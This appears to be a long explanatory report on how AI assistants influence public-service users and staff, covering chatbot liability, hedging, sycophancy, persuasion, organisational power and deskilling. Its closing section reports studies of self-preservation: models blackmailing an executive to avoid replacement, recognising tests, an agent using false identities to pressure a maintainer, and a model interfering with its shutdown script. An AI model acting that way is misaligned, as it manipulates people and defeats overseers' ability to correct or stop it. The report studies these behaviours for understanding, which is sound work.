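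Good routing would help callers reach the right official first time, so they would not have to explain themselves twice. The National Audit Office found that 31.6 million minutes of calls to the department could have been avoided in 2022–23. But the tender also includes "call deflection", which means steering people away from staff and towards automated help. A system that does this can affect whether someone gets benefits, even if it has no power over them.

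Suppose a man calls and says "my money hasn't come". The system classifies this as a question about payment dates, plays him a recording and ends the call. In fact the department has stopped his benefit, and he has a limited time to challenge the decision. An official might have discovered this by asking one more question. Like the tenant whose message an assistant classed as routine, he has received no refusal that anyone could review.

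Deflection figures could make such failures look like success. If the system deflects 300 of every 1,000 callers, and 60 of those give up without an answer, the dashboard shows 300 calls saved. The department could estimate how many gave up by ringing back a sample of deflected callers, or by counting how many call again within a week. It could also let anyone reach a person by asking for one, so that a caller who is wrongly classified is delayed by a few seconds rather than losing her claim.

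DSIT promises that helplines will remain open to those who need them. GOV.UK Chat cannot yet transfer a user to an adviser, though the Government Digital Service is working on this. If departments later cut helpline staff because chatbots have reduced demand, the remaining callers could wait longer, and more people would have to act on a chatbot's answer with no practical way to confirm it.

### What a misled user can claim

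A private company can be made to pay for its chatbot's mistake. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. The airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and caused a loss to the customer, who reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website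 against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

The mother who lost her childcare top-ups would have a harder case. She agreed to terms that made her responsible for checking the chatbot's answers, and each answer reminded her to check. A British court would probably ask whether the government had accepted responsibility for the statement and whether she could reasonably rely on it. The terms and reminders would help the government on both points. No British court seems to have ruled on an official chatbot's answer yet.

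A taxpayer who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer cannot simply keep money that the law does not entitle her to. Which? explains that she still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its own wrong advice only if it was reasonable to rely on it and if enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC looks at whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether she would be left worse off. Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to meet this test because the app keeps telling users to check. HMRC might also argue that the statement was not its own, since another part of government runs the chatbot.

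A user could complain to the department and then, through their MP, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who can recommend compensation but cannot order it. Both complaints would need evidence of what the chatbot wrote. Users can see their conversations for 90 days, and the government keeps its logs for 12 months. Someone who asked in May 2026 about the 2026–27 tax year might not file their return until January 2028, when neither record would be available. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) sensibly advises people to take screenshots.

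American law is at least as strict, and was long before chatbots existed. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder on a disability pension asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing it. The employee gave him an out-of-date rule, he took on extra work, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them, because the government may not pay money that Congress has not authorised.

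This rule exists for a good reason. If a wrong answer could create an entitlement, an official or a chatbot could in effect change the law by mistake, at other taxpayers' expense. But that reason applies less to penalties and interest than to the tax itself. A government could collect the tax the law requires and still promise not to penalise anyone who gave the chatbot the relevant facts and followed its answer. It would then bear a small part of the cost of its chatbot's errors, and would have to keep the logs long enough to check what people told the chatbot and how it answered.

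## How much does an assistant's manner change its influence?

GOV.UK Chat stated flatly that Tax-Free Childcare had no upper income limit. If the answer had begun "I'm not sure, but", a parent reading it in the same app might have looked up the rule. Researchers can test the effect of manner by changing how the assistant behaves while keeping the answer's content and its place in the workflow fixed. They have varied how confident the assistant sounds, how readily it agrees, how hard it tries to persuade and how human it seems.

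### Sounding sure

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The rest of the text was identical.

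| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |

The top row shows how often people reached the AI's answer without seeing it. Showing the answers raised agreement by 22.5 percentage points, and first-person hedges reduced that increase by 6.1 points, about a quarter. The effect of impersonal hedges on the group as a whole could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answers made people less accurate, and first-person hedges reversed a little under half of that loss, though Kim and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

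The hedges helped even though the researchers placed them regardless of whether the answer was right. They seem to have worked by prompting people to search for themselves. In the first-person group, 34% said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search when the AI hedged, compared with 23% when it did not. But 93% of people without the AI had searched, so even a hedged answer replaced most of the searching people would otherwise have done.

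"I'm not sure" may work better than "it's not clear" because it suggests a different source of uncertainty. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the system's limitations, while those who saw impersonal ones more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. First-person hedges also lowered people's rating of how keen they were to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, which gives a vendor competing for users a reason to leave them out. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites evidence that language models already tend to sound decisive and hedge little, which fits with how rarely chatbots decline to answer questions about public services.

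Small changes in an assistant's wording can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's".

Length also makes an answer more convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right, judging only by what it wrote. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, but the extra text did not help them tell right from wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, chance alone would rate the right one higher 50% of the time. Participants would have done so about 54% of the time with long explanations,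 and 57% with no explanation, only a statement of how sure the model was.

The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, separated right answers from wrong ones about 75–78% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording followed those probabilities by keeping only the responses where the two happened to match. People judged the model's answers better, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Participants, most of whom knew little about the subjects, chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

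Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, while these participants had only the model and their own knowledge. A hedge therefore seems most useful to someone who has another way to find the answer. A caseworker with the rulebook open and ten minutes to spare can check the rule when the assistant says "I'm not sure", but one with 40 cases left that afternoon may send the letter anyway and only feel less comfortable about it.

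A hedge is also more useful when it appears on a wrong answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges on exactly the turns where an AI system had made a mistake. People's acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 landed on correct turns. Acceptance of the flagged mistakes fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. An office has to rely on this less precise method because nobody there knows in advance which answers are wrong.

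Some displays of uncertainty can discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer did not raise agreement, but people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They may have taken the display to mean that someone had already checked the answer.

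### Telling people what they want to hear

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

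Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of an AI, one set up to take the user's side and one set up not to. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. One reason may be that the sycophantic version mentioned the other person less often.

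They nevertheless rated the quality of its responses about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on users' ratings may therefore make the models more sycophantic without intending to.

These experiments compared a version that supported the user with one that did not, rather than with no AI, so some of the gap may come from the second version making people doubt themselves. The conflicts were also personal. The closest equivalent at work is probably a manager asking whether she treated an employee fairly. A question about a benefit rule is less similar because she can look up the answer.

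Sycophancy affects influence in two opposite ways, which a simple calculation can show. The share of a caseworker's decisions that an assistant changes is

*u × d × a*

where *u* is the share of cases in which she consults it, *d* is the share of those in which it disagrees with her first view, and *a* is the share of disagreements in which she gives way. Suppose she consults a candid assistant in half her cases, it disagrees in 20% of them, and she gives way 40% of the time. It changes 4 decisions in 100. She likes a sycophantic assistant better, so she consults it in 90% of cases and gives way 60% of the time, but it disagrees in only 4%. It changes about 2 in 100.

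Now suppose her employer adds an instruction to encourage refusals, and the sycophantic assistant starts disagreeing with her in 20% of cases. If she consults and trusts it as much as before, it will change about 11 decisions in 100, far more than the candid one did. All these numbers are invented. Cheng and colleagues measured trust after a single conversation, so their results do not show whether trust would survive this many disagreements.

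The calculation also leaves out what she would have done without the assistant. If she would have asked a colleague who would have talked her out of a bad refusal, then an assistant that agrees with her has influenced the outcome by preserving her first view. Two caseworkers with opposite views of the same claim could each consult such an assistant and become more certain, so an office that hoped for more consistent decisions might get less consistent ones.

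There is less evidence on people's confidence outside personal disputes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 512 people tried to discover a rule. The change in their confidence depended on which of five versions of the task they received, including one labelled "rule confirming" and one that used random sequences.

An assistant can also flatter someone while disagreeing with her. It might praise a caseworker's careful reading of the file and then recommend the opposite of her decision. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successfully changing people's answers. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign anyone to be flattered, but it suggests that praise and agreement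 can have different effects.

### Persuasion by volume

Persuasion experiments usually instruct a model to change someone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade almost 77,000 participants on 707 political issues. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the instructions in the prompt raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

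Developers do most post-training, but an employer with no technical staff can still change the prompt. The employer could therefore make its assistant noticeably more persuasive, though perhaps less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

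The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. An emphatic tone did not explain the AI's advantage, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. As Steyvers and colleagues also found with long explanations, more text made people more convinced without making them better at judging it.

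An employer could limit the length of its assistant's answers without retraining the model, so this source of influence depends partly on how the employer sets up the workflow. If one claim in ten were false, an employee would have three or four errors to catch in a conversation with 37 claims, and about one in a conversation with 12. However, the experiment limited length and speed together, so it cannot show whether shorter answers alone would be enough.

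### From one conversation to daily use

The median conversation in these studies lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid. Few caseworkers spend that long arguing with an assistant, and most workplace assistants are not instructed to persuade their users. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later.

For a political campaign, that decline could undo most of the benefit. It matters less when someone acts on the same day. If an assistant persuades a caseworker on Monday and she sends a refusal that afternoon, the claimant loses the money even if the caseworker changes her mind by Friday. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in donations to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised giving by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers by about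 7 pence. Those donations had already been made by the time people faced a new donation decision some months later, when neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect.

People at work also consult the same assistant repeatedly, which could teach them when to ignore it. Jones and colleagues tested this by having people discuss five difficult two-option questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each. In the early conversations, the AI always argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%.

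Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two were about equally persuasive. People did not notice from the conversations alone that an assistant was always wrong. Most people do little better than guess on these questions, so an experienced caseworker might notice sooner. But caseworkers often get no feedback either, because a wrong refusal may go unchallenged.

The AI persuaded people substantially more when it argued for an answer in conversation than when they saw only a one-line recommendation.

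### Names, voices and job titles

People apply social habits such as politeness to computers even when they know they are using a machine, according to research that Yasseri and colleagues review. Some of the features that prompt this, including fluent conversation and the use of "I", come from the developer's training. The organisation that deploys the assistant may add a name, voice, picture or title such as "adviser". Yasseri and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding speech to text made a system seem more human, so an employer could change how staff see an assistant without changing the model.

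These additions can bring in stereotypes. In a study by Cui and Yasseri, people worked in teams under a manager described as human or AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender. Participants who did not receive an award judged female AI managers particularly harshly. The study measured opinions of the manager, not whether people obeyed, but other research has found that an AI partner's assigned gender also affects whether people cooperate with it.

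Seeming human may matter less than what the assistant writes. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether responses sounded human or machine-like, and the effect of sycophancy held in both styles. In the medical experiment, hedging with "I" made people more cautious but did not make the search engine seem more human.

An assistant's human-like qualities are hard to study because its behaviour and its label as AI or human usually change together. Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The AI may have argued better, or people may have expected an AI to know more, and this comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

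The 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the label separately from the behaviour, which creates four groups. The rates of cooperation below are invented, but they follow the pattern that the researchers found:

| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | 50% | 40% |
| Partner is a bot | 60% | 50% |

Within each column, the label stays the same while the partner changes, and the bot does 10 points better than the human. Within each row, the partner stays the same while the label changes, and the bot label lowers the result by 10 points. If participants were always told the truth, the study would have only the top-left and bottom-right groups, both at 50%, and researchers might conclude that neither behaviour nor label made a difference.

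The label lowered cooperation in that game, but Jones and colleagues' participants were more willing to follow an AI than a person. Cooperating means giving something up for a partner, and Yasseri and colleagues report that people feel less obliged to return a machine's cooperation. Taking advice only requires believing that the adviser is right. A label could therefore make staff less considerate towards an assistant but more inclined to follow its advice.

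Workplace studies seldom vary both an assistant's behaviour and its label. The experiment with the "AI employee" ALEX-3 varied the label and kept the documents identical, so it isolated the effect of the label. A fuller version would also vary the quality or tone of the documents under each label, and researchers would need to explain the deception to participants afterwards.

### Manner compared with workflow

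Three experiments varied both the setting and the assistant's behaviour, and measured the effects of both on the same scale. Kim and colleagues ran one, and Jones and colleagues ran another. The third, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), measured how often people chose sponsored products. People choosing at random would have picked them 20% of the time. Participants picked them 22.4% of the time when the products appeared in search results, 26.8% when a chat assistant listed them, and 61.2% when the assistant tried to persuade participants to choose them.

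| Experiment | Change in the setting | Effect, in percentage points | Change in behaviour | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Showing the AI's answer at all | +22.5 | Adding first-person hedges to half the answers | −6.1 |
| Repeated advice | Revealing the correct answer, when the AI had always been wrong | −27 | A good record instead of a bad one | +46 with feedback, −10 without |
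| Sponsored products | Moving the products from search results to a chat | +4.4 | Having the assistant persuade | +34.4 |

(The 4.4 could be due to chance, and so could the −10.)

The setting seems to matter more in the medical experiment and the assistant's behaviour more in the shopping experiment, partly because the two changed behaviour by different amounts. The medical experiment made a mild change, adding a hedge to every second answer, while the shopping experiment made a drastic one, switching the assistant from listing products to promoting them. Shoppers may also have had no strong preference that would make them resist. In the advice experiment, the effects of setting and behaviour are harder to separate, because the assistant's record affected people only when the setting let them discover it.

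None of these experiments tested a default, a deadline or a duty to justify disagreement. The Kentucky recommendation raised release without money bail by 15 percentage points, but this is not comparable with the 6.1 points for hedging, because the first figure comes from judges deciding real cases and the second from online workers answering quiz questions. The persuasion results use a different unit, points on a scale of agreement. A shift of 12.9 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, and the shift does not show how many would have decided a case differently. Cheng and colleagues' ratings on a seven-point scale have the same limitation.

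A direct comparison would need to test both kinds of change in the same office. Caseworkers could receive hedged or unhedged drafts, and could either reject them freely or have to give a written reason for doing so. Each combination would need some incorrect drafts and a group deciding similar cases without drafts. Researchers could then count the decisions each change altered.

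## Can an assistant gain power without seeking it?

An assistant can become more influential without behaving any differently if the office around it changes. Suppose the caseworkers who used to read every claim themselves leave, and their replacements have only ever worked from the assistant's summaries. The office can then no longer easily do without the assistant, even though the software is the same.

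Sociologists would call this a gain in *power*, a lasting ability to affect what other people do, even when they would prefer something else. Influence does not require a goal, since Kentucky's risk score had none and still affected judges' decisions. It is less clear whether power requires one, because much of the research on power is about people who knew they had it and used it.

### Secretaries, ward attendants and mechanics

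In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962), the sociologist David Mechanic asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and even prison inmates can have more power than their rank suggests. He traced this power to their control over information, people and "instrumentalities", such as equipment and money. One of his examples was a mental hospital where doctors stayed on a ward only briefly and had too much administrative work. The attendants took over some of the doctors' duties in exchange for more say in decisions about patients. If a doctor broke this unwritten bargain, the attendants could withhold information or stop shielding him from the many patients who wanted his attention.

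Mechanic also thought that people gain power by putting effort into work that their superiors find dull. Professors leave supplies, timetables and student complaints to the department secretary, who gains some control over them. An assistant can take on far more of this work than any secretary. A manager who gladly hands over her inbox may not notice that the assistant now decides which complaints reach her.

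The sociologist Michel Crozier found a similar imbalance in France's state-owned tobacco factories. As Crozier explains in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book, rules fixed almost everyone's tasks and seniority settled most promotions, so supervisors had little hold over their staff. But machines broke down unpredictably, and only the maintenance workers could repair them. Each workshop had about a dozen of these highly skilled workers, according to a teaching case from Université Paris-Saclay. They kept their knowledge to themselves, and the repair instructions had disappeared from the factories.

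Crozier concluded that people who control a source of uncertainty have power over those it affects, and that this power is greatest where little else is uncertain. People can gain it without planning to. He writes that in many French public agencies, a junior employee's opinion could settle important matters because the employee happened to hold a strategic position.

However, Crozier also assumed that people use every available means to protect and extend their privileges, as the maintenance workers did by guarding their knowledge. An assistant with no interests of its own would have no reason to do this. His account therefore supports the claim that a position can create power, but someone with interests still has to exploit it. The company that sells the assistant could do so.

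*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) turned these ideas into a theory about departments. A department gains power if it copes with uncertainty on behalf of others, is central to the organisation's work, and is hard to replace. It is more central the more other departments depend on it and the sooner the organisation would suffer if it stopped working. The department must cope with uncertainty, not just face it, so a sales department with unpredictable customers gains power only if it still brings in steady orders.

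The team tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, which all had the same simple set of departments. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the results were clear. Later support was weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, studied 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory was open to the kinds of criticism made of earlier models, which had been accused of neglecting how power works inside organisations. Managers, for example, can often choose who copes with an uncertainty and whether to keep a substitute ready.

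### A benefits office before and after its staff leave

The theory was about departments, so applying it to software is only an analogy. But the analogy helps explain how an assistant could gain power while its job stays the same.

Imagine a benefits office that receives 300 new claims a week. An assistant reads each claim, asks for missing documents, writes a summary and chooses a caseworker. The office has ten experienced caseworkers, who could each process 30 claims a week without it. Over the next two years six of them leave. Because the assistant makes the work faster, the office hires only three replacements, who could each process 10 a week unaided. (All these numbers are invented.)

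| | Ten experienced caseworkers | Four experienced, three new |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with uncertainty | The assistant works out what each claim is about, and staff notice when it misreads one | The assistant does the same, but fewer staff notice |
| Centrality | All 300 claims pass through the assistant | All 300 claims pass through the assistant |
| Difficulty of replacement | Staff could process 300 claims a week without it | Staff could process 150 |

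At first, the office could have switched the assistant off for a month and still kept up. After the departures, 600 people would be left waiting if the assistant failed for four weeks.

The change also affects how many mistakes the office will put up with. Suppose the assistant sends 40 claims a week to the wrong queue, and the manager wants as few delayed claims as possible. With ten experienced caseworkers, she should switch it off, because her staff could process every claim on time. With the smaller team, switching it off would delay 150 claims a week, so she keeps it. Its error rate could more than triple before switching it off would reduce delays.

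The attendants in Mechanic's hospital could threaten to stop cooperating. The assistant makes no threats, but its vendor can raise the price when the contract comes up for renewal. If temporary staff to cover the missing 150 claims would cost £5,000 a week, the vendor could raise its price by almost that much before the office would save money by leaving. A rival product would limit the increase if the office could move its records and settings across, but the office would still depend on having an assistant.

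Crozier's work also suggests how the vendor could lose this power. The tobacco factories' experts were powerful only as long as nobody could reduce their work to rules. If the office keeps a written record of how it wants claims sorted, including the exceptions its experienced staff knew about, another supplier or a new caseworker can take over more easily. If those exceptions exist only in the assistant's settings, the office depends on the vendor much as the factories depended on their experts when the repair instructions were missing.

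### Do doctors lose skills when software helps them?

The office in this example became dependent because people left. Staff who stay might also get worse at work they no longer do alone. The best-known evidence for this comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark possible ones on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19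 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

Other changes at the centres might explain the fall in adenoma detection. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload could be responsible. The number rose mainly because Poland had suspended a national screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

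*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Another reason for doubt is that when AI was switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, one might expect them to do at least as well with it as they had originally.

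A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
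|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced doctors, though, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the drop in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

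Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have relaxed because they were used to having help, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill is temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

### People who never learn the work

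Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI give clearer evidence of a short-term effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. This may overstate the gap, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and someone who could not do fractions could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they checked everyone's ability beforehand and analysed results from 585 people. The gap shrank to 71% against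 77% but was still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, though this difference could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the less motivated may have asked for more answers. The session also took about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, unlike an employee whose job depends on her work.

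*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also concludes that the loss depends on how people use the assistant. It adds that assistants that withhold direct answers can prevent the loss, but that earlier studies have not shown that people who use them do better than people who learn without AI.

These experiments are more relevant to the three new caseworkers than to the four experienced ones. The new caseworkers have no skill to lose yet, but they may never acquire it if the assistant always gives them the answer, and their manager may not notice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people went on to do worse without AI than their results with it had suggested. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who did best with an AI's help in a game tended to do worse when they played alone.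 A manager who judged her staff by their work with the assistant might therefore put the wrong person in charge when it failed.

Evidence from real workplaces is still scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. For an office, losing people is probably a larger and more certain cause of dependence than lost skill. In the benefits example, the departures halved what staff could do unaided, whereas people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment did about 8% worse than the comparison group once the assistant was removed.

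### From one office to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose power in much the same way. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These needs give ordinary people some leverage even under rulers who care little about them. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want.

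People could lose power to AI systems even if no system seeks it. Each company replaces staff with AI because its competitors are doing so. A government that draws most of its revenue from automated firms then depends less on its citizens' consent, and can more easily ignore them when they ask for protection. Meanwhile, AI produces more of the news and entertainment that shape what people ask for. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these changes would reinforce one another and become irreversible, which they regard as an existential catastrophe. In Hickson and colleagues' terms, people would lose power because they had become easy to replace.

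Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He expects AI's future to include conflict, reversals and differences between countries, so he thinks a smooth decline is unlikely.

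This resistance has happened on a small scale. Wikipedia's editors won limits on a bot, Poland scrapped its profiling of unemployed people, and New York's new mayor said he would close a chatbot that gave illegal advice. Resistance can also be slow, as it was against Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance works partly because institutions need the people who resist. Crozier describes French public employees who protested by following every rule exactly, which brought work to a halt because their managers relied on them to be flexible. An office that could give the same work to an assistant would have less to fear from such a protest. People would still have their votes, which do not depend on whether anyone needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues also do not think the outcome is inevitable, since they call for research, regulation and international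 coordination to prevent it. The disagreement is largely about whether people will resist while they still have enough leverage to succeed. Neither paper can settle this, because one extrapolates from current trends and the other relies on historical analogies.

### Assistants that used private information against staff

An assistant's position can give it influence, but what it does with that influence depends on its disposition. Two assistants could have access to the same inbox, and one might use it only to sort messages while the other used it to get its way. Disposition also affects whether an assistant extends its influence beyond its task, or resists when people try to take that influence back.

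In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Lynch and colleagues that tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. The models could read and send company email. Models from every developer sometimes used information or access against the company or its staff. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and came across private information that could embarrass him. Claude Opus 4 threatened the executive in 96% of runs, while some other models did so far less often.

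The models all had the same access, so the differences between them came from their dispositions. Mechanic's account of power explains how the models got information about other people that they could use, but not why some used it much more than others.

The rates do not show how often this would happen in a real office, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. The models almost never made threats when nobody planned to replace them and their goals did not conflict with the company's. Telling them not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

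Anthropic has reported that the Claude models it released from autumn 2025 onwards rarely or never did this in the same test. That is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour in real offices than it appears, because developers can train a model to avoid a well-known scenario and models can recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, harmful behaviour became more common in some scenarios.

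The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in August 2026 that an agent had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer. Maintainers decide which changes go into a piece of software, so someone without that authority can get a change accepted by persuading them. Inventing several people can make a request look more popular than it is. The agent's role in the work does not explain the false identities, unless somebody told it to use them. One case cannot show how common such conduct is.

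Other tests have examined whether a model will give up control. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of tasks and warned it that a script would shut it down before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs, the model interfered with the script even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Palisade suggested that the cause might be training that rewards models for completing tasks. If so, a model could resist handing back control even if gaining power is not its goal, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing its work.

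### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has published and revised a Model Spec since 2024. Both cover gaining influence, using it and giving it up:

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
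| Gaining influence | Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways, and should be willing to refuse power it ought not to have | Models should not gather resources as a goal in itself |
| Using it | Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument | Models should not steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by leaving things out |
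| Giving it up | Claude should not undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down | Models should not pursue self-preservation or try to avoid being shut down |

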